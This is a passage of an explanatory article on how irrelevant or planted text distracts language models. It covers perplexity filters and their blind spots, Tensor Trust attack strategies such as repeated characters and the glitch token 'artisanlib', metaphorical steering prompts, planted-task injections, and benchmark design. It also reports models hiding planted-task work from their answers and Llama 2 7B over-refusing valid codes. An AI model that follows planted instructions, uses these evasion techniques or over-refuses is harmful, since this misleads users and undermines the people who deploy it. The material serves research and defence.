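- **Length of the prompt.** PromptWizard's prompts were nearly three times as long on average, so the spurious prompts did not win by being longer. This control does not measure the length of the answers.
- **Similarity to the task.** The researchers turned each prompt and each task description into a list of numbers and compared their directions. The spurious prompts were hardly closer to the tasks than random unrelated text was. A request to write only the final answer would pass this check too, because it mentions no subject.
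- **Size of the generator.** When a 4B model wrote the candidates, Qwen3.5-27B's GSM8K score was 79.3% instead of 92.0%. If any strange text would do, a better writer should not matter so much.
- **Parts of the prompt.** For the smallest model on the murder mysteries, five separate searches ended with prompts made of the same seven parts. The formatting rule alone gave results close to chance, and in the full sequence, adding the prohibitions brought the largest final gain. These prompts also recast the answer options as objects, such as four catalogue cards of which the model must file one. They avoid the subject of the task but describe its structure quite well.

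### How much of the gibberish is gibberish

In another test, the generator had to fill 65% to 90% of each prompt with invented strings of letters, digits and punctuation. Qwen3.5-27B reached 55.2% accuracy on GPQA with the best of these prompts, compared with 54.4% with the readable spurious prompts and 41.1% with the best general prompt.

Each gibberish prompt mixed meaningless strings with plain English. In the published example for accuracy, the English parts tell the model to stop, pick one mark, and write no extra text. The result therefore shows that such instructions don't need a story around them, but it doesn't show that the meaningless strings improved the answers. Testing the same English words without the strings would show whether the strings helped.

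Meaningless tokens may still affect a model's answers. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) found that placing them between the system message and the question improved accuracy on mathematics. When the tokens came at the end of the input, the model repeated them and got every answer wrong.

The choice of filler tokens also matters. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. With ten worked examples, the model multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time. Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours cut it to nearly zero. None of the filler contained information about the problem, so even a choice of filler that looks neutral can determine an experiment's results.

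### Steering towards a chosen kind of answer

Batorski and colleagues also used the search to find prompts that made models choose the first option, give wrong answers, or return certain kinds of number. The table compares the results for Qwen3.5-27B with those of a plain command such as "Always pick the first answer":

| Goal | Benchmark | Plain command | Spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | GPQA | 92.2% | 99.7% |
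| First option | OpenBookQA | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| Wrong answer | GPQA | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answer | OpenBookQA | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| Even number | GSM8K | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| Prime number | GSM8K | 65.7% | 15.4% |
| Number below 10 | GSM8K | 78.0% | 18.3% |

The prompts do steer models towards the first option, but their content is related to that goal. To produce them, the researchers told the generator what they wanted and asked it to convey this indirectly. One prompt describes a cave where only the first breath leaves a visible cloud, and adds that when options appear, the first is the only one present. This is a metaphorical instruction to choose the first option. The prompt for wrong answers similarly tells the model to select the option that feels like a mistake. Gibberish, which can convey few such hints, produced the first option only 56.7% of the time on GPQA.

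The metaphors worked surprisingly well on smaller models. With the plain command, OLMo-3-7B chose the first option on OpenBookQA 24.4% of the time, about what one would expect if it ignored the command. With the spurious prompt, it did so 73.7% of the time. This may be because the story repeats the hint in several ways, while the command gives it only once.

Some of the other results may not show steering. Random guessing on GPQA's four options gives a wrong answer 75% of the time, so the 72.2% result is unremarkable. The OpenBookQA result is better evidence of steering, because the model normally gets over 95% of those questions right.

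The prompt for even numbers mentions doubling and matched pairs, but the paper does not report how often models give even answers without it. Even answers are probably common in school arithmetic, since the product of two whole numbers is odd only when both are odd, so a rate of 68.9% could be close to normal. With the prime-number prompts, all four models gave primes between 14.4% and 15.4% of the time. Such similar rates across very different models suggest that the prompts had little effect and that about 15% of answers are prime anyway.

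### Transfer to other models and tasks

Batorski and colleagues tested the prompts they had found for OLMo-3-7B on other tasks and models. With the GSM8K prompt, OLMo scored 89.7% on GSM8K, while Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8%, well below the 53.2% it reached with its own prompt. Prompts did carry over between the two mathematics benchmarks, as OLMo scored 84.8% on GSM8K with the MATH500 prompt.

With the prompt from MedQA, a medical exam, OLMo's GSM8K score fell to 14.2% and Qwen3.5-0.8B's fell to 0.1%. This is probably because prompts for multiple-choice exams end with a request for an option letter, but GSM8K questions have no options.

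The researchers conclude that the prompts exploit quirks of one model on one benchmark. The prompts that worked across all benchmarks are evidence against this, at least for the largest model. Differences in answer format and in how much each model writes could explain much of the poor transfer.

### Perplexity

One way to look for strange text is to measure its perplexity, or how unexpected it is to a language model. For a text of *t* tokens:

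$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose the four tokens of a short text have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. If the last token is replaced by a stray one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity rises to 20. On average, the model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

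Perplexity does not measure meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three sentences with their perplexity under GPT-2:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

Reversing the meaning does not even double the figure, while a harmless typo multiplies it by nearly eight.

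### What a perplexity filter catches and misses

A perplexity filter flags text whose perplexity is above a threshold. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested this on 1,407 harmful requests with strings added by a search program to get around a model's safety training. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2. These strings raise perplexity because each token is unlikely to follow the one before it.

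The same filter misses text that reads normally. Alon and Kamfonas also collected 79 prompts that people had written to get round safety training, and these scored about the same as ordinary text. The stories about archivists and caves are grammatical English, so a filter would probably let them through, although it should catch the gibberish versions. The filter also misses long repetitions. Requests ending in 20 exclamation marks scored below 18, because after a few marks the next one is easy to predict. The 500 brackets under Claire's signature would look equally harmless.

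A perplexity filter can also miss a short random string in a long text. Suppose Claire's email has 400 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, and somebody adds 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole email rises only from 20 to about 27. If the filter checks ten tokens at a time, a stretch inside the string has a perplexity of 10,000.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both the whole-prompt and ten-token versions of the filter. They set the threshold at the highest score among a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Both versions caught nearly all machine-made strings, but the whole-prompt version also flagged 6.3% of ordinary requests on average, and the ten-token version flagged 8.9%, rising to 16% with one of the five models. Jain and colleagues call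 wrongly flagging this many requests untenable if the system refuses every flagged request, and suggest sending flagged requests to further checks instead.

Code is a common source of false alarms. A program may contain a password hash or a long identifier, which looks much like an attacker's string because a model can't predict its characters from the text before it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. Alon and Kamfonas found that some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, and some contained misspellings or languages other than English.

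Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length because the attacks were usually longer. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set but none of the 23 written by people.

Later attack programs produce more fluent text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that these attacks can match the perplexity of normal prompts. Their detector flags a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty from token to token and ignores isolated jumps. It uses the system message as its baseline for normal text. Batorski and colleagues put their spurious prompts in the system message, so the detector would treat those prompts as the baseline.

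## Distraction and prompt injection

Distracting text can get into a document by accident, or an outsider can add it to change what the model does. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a council's report on its bus service, and a bad scan has left half a page of random characters in one copy. The characters might weaken the effect of the user's instruction, so that the model skips the section on fares or stops early, but they contain no instructions that could give it another task.

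In a second copy, an editor has forgotten to delete a note asking a colleague to cut the text to fifty words. The note is a distractor instruction because it reads like an order, but the editor didn't mean it for the model. In a third copy, a bus company that supplied some of the figures has added a prompt injection, a line in white letters on a white page that tells AI models to recommend the company.

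The summary should be equally good in all three cases. The second and third copies can look much alike to a model, since both contain an instruction inside the material, but a model can handle both correctly by treating the whole report as material. The difference matters more to whoever deploys the model, because the editor's note is fixed, while the company can test its line on the same model and reword it until it works. A model that ignores 98% of leftover notes may be good enough for office documents, but an attacker can search for the kinds of instructions it still follows.

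### Dropping one instruction and adopting another

An injection succeeds only if the model drops the user's instruction, at least in part, and adopts the outsider's. (A model that summarises the report well and then recommends the bus company has dropped part of its task, because the user asked only for what the report says.) The chance of success is therefore:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{drop}) \times P(\text{adopt} \mid \text{drop})$$

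Suppose the model drops the user's instruction 4% of the time and adopts the planted one in half of those cases, so the injection works 2% of the time. If the attacker adds distracting text that raises the drop rate to 20%, and the adoption rate stays at half, the injection works 10% of the time. But the added text might also distract the model from the planted instruction. If the model then adopts it in only 5% of the cases where it drops the user's instruction, the injection works 1% of the time. Distracting text therefore helps the attacker only if it raises the drop rate by a larger factor than it lowers the adoption rate.

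Unusual text can distract a model without making it do what the attacker wants. In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) put a long run of one letter before a request that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, normally refused. Bard did not grant the request, but it replied in Thai, though nobody had asked it to.

### Tensor Trust

The run of letters came from an online game, also called Tensor Trust, which the researchers built to collect attacks. Each player has a bank account guarded by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The player chooses a secret access code and writes text that goes before and after whatever a visitor types. The model should reply "access granted" to the code and to nothing else. Other players, who see neither the code nor the surrounding text, try to get the same reply so they can take some of the money. The published data has 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences.

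The researchers used this data to test other models with two measures. One is the share of attacks that a model resists. The other is the share of correct codes that it accepts, which matters because a model could resist every attack by refusing everybody. These are the results for 775 attacks that tried to get in without the code:

| Model | Attacks resisted | Correct codes accepted |
|---|---|---|
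| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.1% | 19.1% |
| Claude 2.0 | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 45.4% |
| Code Llama 34B | 41.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.4% | 89.2% |

Llama 2 7B ranked second at resisting attacks, but it also rejected four out of five correct codes. When it rejected one of them, it said that denying people access because of their answer to a question was not ethical.

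GPT-3.5 scored low partly because of how the researchers built the test. Players had developed their attacks against this model, and the researchers kept only attacks that fooled at least two of three reference models, one of which was GPT-3.5. The 66-point gap therefore overstates how much safer GPT-4 was. GPT-4 still did far better than the other models that weren't used to select the attacks. Toyer and colleagues suspect that it could follow defences written for GPT-3.5 but was less vulnerable to that model's known weaknesses.

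### Repeated characters and a rare token

To find out how the attacks worked, Toyer and colleagues took 3,912 distinct attacks that had apparently succeeded and used a program to group them by the strings they had in common. They then inspected the groups and labelled 16 strategies. The table shows six of these. The last column matches them to the two steps above and is not part of the study:

| Strategy | Attacks | Step it mainly helps |
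|---|---|---|
| Ask or order the model directly | 374 | adopting |
| Begin with the same characters repeated many times | 304 | dropping |
| Dictate how the reply should begin | 221 | adopting |
| Suggest that the earlier text was ambiguous or wrong | 193 | dropping |
| Tell the model to change or ignore its instructions | 161 | both |
| Include the rare token "artisanlib" | 83 | dropping |

Repeated characters appear in about 8% of the attacks by this count, and "artisanlib" in about 2%. The researchers call the counts very rough. The program assigned an attack to a group only if that group made up at least half of the attack, so one that combined several strategies might count towards only one group or none. The true number of attacks with repeated characters is probably higher.

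Players seem to have used the repeated characters to make the defender's text look unrelated to what followed. This fits the evidence that a long run of them can leave a model in much the same state as it is in at the start of a new text. Some players used paragraphs of random text for the same purpose.

"artisanlib" is a glitch token that GPT-3.5 could not repeat. Toyer and colleagues report that adding it to an attack often made the model ignore the defender's text before or after the attack. A player could have found the token on a public list, and it spread quickly a few weeks into the game because players could read and reuse the attacks made on their own accounts. Its effect seems to conflict with the finding that glitch tokens hardly affect a model's handling of nearby words. However, the players were searching for whatever worked best on one model, and the published example repeats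 the token several times, so some of the effect may come from the repetition.

The counts show what players put in attacks that worked. Comparing the same attacks with and without the repeated characters would give stronger evidence of the characters' effect. A small test on real chatbots also gives some reason for caution. The researchers adapted three of the game's attacks, one of which used repeated characters, to ask ChatGPT, Claude and Bard for a joke they normally declined to tell. One attack worked reliably on all the chatbots, but the other two did no better than a control that put part of a bicycle review before the request.

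### Message roles in 2023

In the game, the defender's opening text was a system message and the attack was a user message. A model that gave system messages priority should have resisted more attacks with this arrangement than with others. Toyer and colleagues tried five arrangements on 100 attacks each, and GPT-3.5 resisted between 19% and 31% of them. It resisted 25% with the game's arrangement, 31% when every message was a user message, and 28% when only the attack was a system message, which should have been the worst case. With only 100 attacks per arrangement, these differences could easily be chance, so GPT-3.5 had evidently learned little about which role should take priority.

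Zhan and colleagues' tests with forged control tokens showed that newer models rely more on roles. An attacker has more to gain from forging roles once a model has learned to rely on them.

### Leftover instructions in ordinary documents

Accidental instructions, like the editor's note in the bus report, have received less attention than attacks. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for them called DistractionIF. Each test case has one task, such as translating, polishing or extracting facts, and a document that contains three distractor instructions. The distractors come from a list of about 40, which includes requests for JSON, an exact word count, a poem or an explanation for a child. A few are closer to attacks, such as one that falsely claims to have the highest priority.

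Gemini 3 Pro wrote the documents to look like email threads, drafts with comments, or text copied from a web page along with its buttons and labels. In one case, the task is to extract names, places and times from a report on a computer failure. Comments below the report ask for lines of at most 15 characters, for Python code that follows a style guide, and for the key points as a numbered list. All three requests are addressed to colleagues working on other things.

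The researchers presented the cases in three ways, with the task and the document in the same message, with the document first and the task in a later message, or with the task in the system message and the document in the user's message. GPT-4o judged each answer on five criteria: whether it did the task, whether it ignored each of the three distractors, and whether its format was right. An answer passed only if it met all five.

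With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family (0.6 billion parameters) passed 65.97% of cases on average, while the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. Su and colleagues call this "inverse scaling", meaning that performance falls as models grow. In their explanation, a small model treats the whole document as one block of text, while a large one looks for structure in it, decides which part is the real content, and reads the stray notes as requests about that part.

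### How far the inverse-scaling claim holds

The strict scoring makes the fall look larger than it would on a single criterion. If the five criteria were independent and equally hard, a pass rate of 65.97% would mean meeting each one 92% of the time, and a pass rate of 37.6% would mean meeting each one 82% of the time:

$$0.92^5 \approx 0.66, \qquad 0.82^5 \approx 0.37$$

A drop from 92% to 82% is still a decline, but a much less dramatic one. The calculation is only a rough guide because the criteria are not independent. A model that obeys one stray note is probably more likely to obey the next.

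A bigger problem is that Su and colleagues scored only documents that contained distractors, so the test has no baseline without them. Suppose a model always lists extracted facts in numbered form. It would fail the case about the computer failure, where one criterion is whether the model ignored the request for a numbered list, even though it would have written the same list without the request. Larger models may have stronger formatting habits, such as adding headings, and the published scores don't distinguish those habits from distraction.

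The criteria can also penalise good behaviour. In the same case, an answer fails if it comments on the Python style guide, even though a model that does its task and then asks about an odd request has done nothing wrong under OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

A model with 0.6 billion parameters passes two thirds of the cases, which is also surprising because a pass is supposed to require a correct translation, a working program or the like. The tasks may be easy, or the judge may have focused more on the distractors than on the quality of the work. Su and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4o's judgements for each of several representative models and found few disagreements, so the judge is unlikely to be badly unreliable.

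Results from outside the Qwen3 family are evidence against a general rule that larger models are more distractible. Su and colleagues report that the leading commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better than the others, although none resisted the distractors fully. These models are presumably among the largest in the study, so they should have been among the worst if size itself made models distractible. More likely, something about how Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models to follow instructions made the larger ones too ready to follow them when reasoning was off, and other developers' training partly prevents this. Most of the tested models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

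Reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3's dense models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. It raised the scores of the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because one of the models that improved has 30 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion at a time, while a dense model with 32 billion got worse. The design could be responsible, but so could differences in training, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that they had no dense models large enough to separate the effects of design and size.

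### Perplexity of good and distracted answers

To look for a cause, Su and colleagues measured how expected the good and the distracted answers were to models of different sizes. They took 131 cases in which the 235-billion-parameter model had failed all five criteria. For each of these, they had its distracted answer and a good answer written by Gemini 3 Pro. They then computed the perplexity of both answers under six smaller Qwen3 models and divided one by the other:

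$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{PPL}(\text{distracted answer})}{\text{PPL}(\text{good answer})}$$

A high margin means that the model finds the distracted answer much less natural than the good one.

| Model | Good answer | Distracted answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
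| Qwen3-14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

The margin shrinks as models grow beyond 1.7 billion parameters. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models score lower because they lose the ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

But the largest Qwen3 model wrote all the distracted answers in this comparison, and Gemini wrote all the good ones. The larger a Qwen3 model is, the more its writing probably resembles the largest one's, so the more it should favor those answers regardless of their content. A fairer test would take both answers from the same model.

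The margin is also wider than it looks, because perplexity is an average per token. If a good answer and a distracted answer each have 100 tokens, a margin of 1.3 makes the good one 1.3¹⁰⁰, or about 250 billion, times as probable. However, a model would hardly ever write either answer word for word. The models' own answers had a perplexity of 1.5 to 1.8, far below that of the good answers, so both texts in the test are rather unlike what the model would write.

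### Rewards for ignoring distractors

Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to resist distractors, using a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. Here the reward was the share of the five criteria that the answer met. In the usual form of the method, the program compares each reward *r* with the average for the group and divides by the spread σ:

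$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

If four answers score 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the first has a positive *A* and becomes more probable, the last becomes less probable, and the two in the middle have no effect. Partial credit helps training because an answer that resists two of the three distractors scores higher than one that resists none.

The training used 2,000 new cases, all with the task and the document in the same message. The table shows the scores before and after:

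| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Task and document in one message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Document first, task in a later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Task in the system message | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.6% | 29.3% |

The largest gain, 15.5 points, came in an arrangement not used in training, and the model became no worse at following real instructions. The last two rows are important because a model could score well on DistractionIF by ignoring formatting requests from anyone. But the training cases came from the same program as the test and used the same list of distractors, so the gains might be smaller with new kinds of distractors.

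The results also cast doubt on the perplexity explanation, since a model can evidently become much harder to distract with hardly any change in the margin. Training raised the model's average score from 59.1% to 69.3%, above the 0.6-billion-parameter model's 66%. But the margin rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, still far below the small model's 2.24.

### Whole tasks as distractors

The distractors in DistractionIF are short remarks, but in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested attacks in which an outsider plants a whole unrelated task, such as a logic puzzle, a programming problem or a sum, with an instruction to prioritize it. They expected reasoning models to be especially vulnerable because such tasks give the models something to reason about.

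The real task was in the system message, and the planted one was in the user's message. For comparison, the researchers also tried four standard injections that contained a command but no puzzle. The table shows accuracy on an exam of general knowledge and on a test of using software tools. Where there are two figures, they are the worst and best results across five kinds of planted task:

| Model | Exam, clean | Exam, planted task | Exam, command only | Tools, clean | Tools, planted task | Tools, command only |
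|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0% | 84.9–89.9% | 88.9% | 55.3% | 52.5–53.7% | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | under 1% | under 1% | 49.8% | 9.2–44.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3% | 7.9–23.1% | 15.3% | 56.4% | 34.5–52.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | under 1–12.8% | 1.6% | 55.6% | 36.3–49.2% | 55.4% |

On the exam, the puzzles seem to have added little, because a command alone did about as much damage and simple sums did as much as competition mathematics. Most of the harm there is ordinary prompt injection. The tool test is better evidence for the researchers' idea, because commands alone barely affected the models, while planted tasks lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by up to 41 points and Qwen3-8B's by up to 19. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote an average of 3,994 tokens with a planted programming problem, compared with 347 on the clean test.

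The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did worse on the exam than the 4-billion-parameter one. Claude, a commercial model that is probably much larger than either, had a far smaller drop in score than both. Similarly, in the DistractionIF results, larger Qwen3 models were weaker but the leading commercial models were not.

Someone who reads only the final answers would miss some cases of distraction. Zhang and colleagues had another model sort the distracted cases. In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's and 30% of Claude's, the model worked on the planted task in its reasoning but gave no sign of it in its answer.

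### A defence by training on planted tasks

Zhang and colleagues also trained four small models to ignore planted tasks. They added such tasks to ordinary prompts, collected answers from several stronger models, and kept about 5,100 good answers for the small models to imitate. In a second stage, they used 1,500 pairs of answers to train the models to prefer a good answer to a distracted or wrong one.

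For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy with planted tasks rose from 4.5% to 57.8% on the exam and from 28.3% to 76.0% in mathematics. Imitation alone accounted for nearly all of the exam gain, reaching 55.8%, while training on the pairs alone reached only 4.9%. A model that almost always follows the planted task probably needs to see examples of good answers before it can learn much from paired comparisons.

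Even after training, the model scored 26 points below its clean exam score of 84.0%. Another model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, gained only 8.8 points on the exam. The training also used the same five kinds of planted task as the test, so it is unclear how well the defence would work against other kinds.

The paper also states that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models easier to distract, but its figures show the opposite. The model trained this way scored higher under every kind of planted task. Su and colleagues' results suggest that the effect depends on what the training rewards.

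### Ranking instructions and separating them from data

These defences rank instructions by their source, so that a system message overrides a user message when they conflict. They also separate instructions from data, so that nothing in a document counts as an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* uses both methods.

Developers can teach a model to rank instructions by building examples in which a lower-ranking message contradicts a higher-ranking one, and training the model to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent. They also need examples where the two are compatible and the model should follow both, or it will learn to ignore users. The models in Tensor Trust that often rejected correct codes are an example of refusing too much.

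The two ideas lead to different behaviour when an instruction in the material doesn't conflict with anything. Here is how they would apply to the bus report:

| Text in the report | Under ranking alone | Under separation |
|---|---|---|
| A note asking for French, when the user asked for English | ignore it | ignore it |
| A note asking for a numbered list, when the user set no format | may follow it, because nothing conflicts | ignore it |
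| A template for summaries, which the user said to follow | follow it | follow it, because the user's instruction refers to it |

Many of the distractors in DistractionIF are like the second row. A request for a numbered list does not contradict a request to extract names and dates, so a model could rank its instructions correctly and still fail. The third row shows why developers can't simply train models to disregard every instruction in a document. People often want a model to follow a recipe, fill in a form or work through a list of corrections, and the model has to recognise when the user wants it to follow some of the document's instructions.

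Models have more trouble separating instructions from material when it is unclear where the material begins. Before training, Qwen3-8B passed 54.0% of the DistractionIF cases with the task and document in one message, and 63.4% with the document in an earlier message. After training, the two pass rates were almost equal, so the model had apparently learned to find the boundary from the content. *ASIDE*, described in the first section, instead marks every token of the material by rotating its embedding. This method only works if the software can identify the material, and it often can't when a user pastes a report into a chat window.

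Both kinds of training only make a model less likely to act on the wrong part of its input. Most companies that deploy models therefore also limit what a model can do after it reads untrusted text, for example by requiring the user's approval before it sends an email.

### Injection rates in 2026

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In Anthropic's results, which are the most detailed, the attack success rate depends heavily on where the model works, which safeguards are in place and how many attempts an attacker gets.

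According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 test scenarios where it operated a web browser. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, with reasoning on and no safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, compared with 50.7% for the older Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5% with reasoning on and zero in all 129 scenarios with reasoning off. Opus 5's result is therefore a smaller improvement than a fall from 31.5% to zero would suggest.

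A score of zero also doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If attacks could succeed in 1% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no failures about 27% of the time.

Repeated attempts can raise the success rate even more. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 tests of Opus 4.6, a single attack in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

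The growth from 17.8% to 78.6% is slower than independent attempts would produce. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, ten would be enough to reach 86%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{10} \approx 0.86$$

Nearly all attacks therefore seem to fail in some situations, while in others they succeed quickly. An attacker who can choose the situation will succeed more often than one would expect from the average success rate for a single attempt.

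Tests by outside companies, like Anthropic's own, have found that prompt injection succeeds less often against newer models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. A month later, The Decoder reported that 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

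Comparing companies is harder because they report results differently. VentureBeat found that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to other services. OpenAI also reported the share of attacks resisted, while Anthropic reports the share that succeeded. The July figures may already be out of date, because Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 5, including Claude Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

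Injection tests count how often an attacker's goal is met, so these rates don't measure accidental distraction. They would not include a model that cuts the bus summary to fifty words because of the editor's note. Safeguards that look for signs of an attack may also let the note through, because it is not malicious.

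## How to test whether a model resists distraction

Developers can measure how often irrelevant text spoils an answer by running the same tasks with and without it. The hard part is keeping everything else the same in both runs, and there is no settled standard for this yet. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST about a draft guide to automated tests, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

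### Tasks and distractors

The tasks need answers that a program can check, such as a number, an option letter or code that passes a set of tests. Translating Claire's email is a poor test task because the email has many good translations. Asking for the day of the meeting would be better.

Templates make it easy to produce many such tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used nine school arithmetic problems with names and numbers left blank. Filling in the blanks gave about 100,000 versions of each problem, and a formula gives the right answer to each.

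The added text must leave the answer unchanged. Random letters and rows of brackets always do, and GSM-DC's graphs guarantee that added arithmetic facts do too. Other meaningful text needs checking. *WinSyn* (2026), which builds questions about simulated company emails, settles all the answers before adding distractors. It adds out-of-office replies and maintenance notices without further checks because they contain nothing about the company's projects. For riskier additions, such as a thread containing a mistake and its later correction, a language model checks that no answer would change. Lee and colleagues also had a model confirm that each look-alike distractor did not change the question's premise.

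### Controls for length and position

A distractor makes the input longer, so a tester also needs a version with neutral text of the same length in the same place. This splits the total loss in two:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{distractor}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{neutral}} - A_{\text{distractor}})}_{\text{content}}$$

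Here *A* is accuracy. The tester should match the length in tokens, because a rare string can take many more tokens than ordinary words with the same number of characters.

A badly chosen control can lead a tester to the wrong explanation for a drop in accuracy. When Liu tested whether a model could find a code, hiding about 32,000 tokens of filler from the model's attention lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the filler visible did not lower it at all. A tester who used hidden filler as the control would have blamed the drop on length. Visible filler is not always neutral either. *Score × Decoder* (2026) found that a countdown improved a model's results while a row of dots did little, perhaps because countdowns are familiar from training. It is therefore safer to try several kinds of neutral text, as Liu did with random numbers, random words and a repeated sentence.

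Tests also need to control for position. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) put 300 records in every input, padded each distractor to a fixed number of words, and balanced the position of the needed record between the beginning, middle and end. Position may not always matter much. Kukreja and colleagues found that irrelevant text lowered the score for the right answer by about the same amount whether it came before the question, in the middle or at the end. But they tested short factual prompts on fairly small models, so other tests should still balance position.

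### A worked example with 1,000 items

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 items with and without a distractor and gets these results:

| | Right with distractor | Wrong with distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 750 | 50 |
| Wrong when clean | 20 | 180 |

The distractor breaks 50 right answers and mends 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls by 3 points, from 80% to 77%. With *b* broken items, *c* mended items and *n* items in total, the standard error of the fall is:

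$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{70 - 0.9}}{1000} \approx 0.0083$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 1.4 to 4.6 points. If the tester had treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would have been −0.6 to 6.6 points, which includes zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the differences question by question for this reason. Another check, McNemar's test, uses only the 70 items that changed. If changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right were equally likely, a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur only about once in 2,000 tests.

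A developer can use the 3-point fall to estimate how much the distractor lowers the model's score over many similar tasks, and so decide whether it is worth removing from the input. Given the interval, the fall is probably real but its size is uncertain, so a second model that lost 4 points might be no worse.

The share of items that changed, 7%, measures how much individual results depend on the irrelevant text. This matters when other software acts on each answer, because a newly right answer doesn't undo a newly wrong one elsewhere. Users who would otherwise have got a right answer have a 50 in 800, or 6.25%, chance of getting a wrong one. The 50 items that became wrong are worth reading one by one, since they may have a common cause.

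Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the distractor, because many models give different answers when asked the same question twice. The tester can measure this variation by comparing two runs without the distractor, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test. If 20 answers change from right to wrong between those runs and 20 from wrong to right, chance could account for all 20 corrected answers in the main test and about 20 of the 50 that became wrong. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a controlled experiment can then detect differences several times smaller than it could with single answers.

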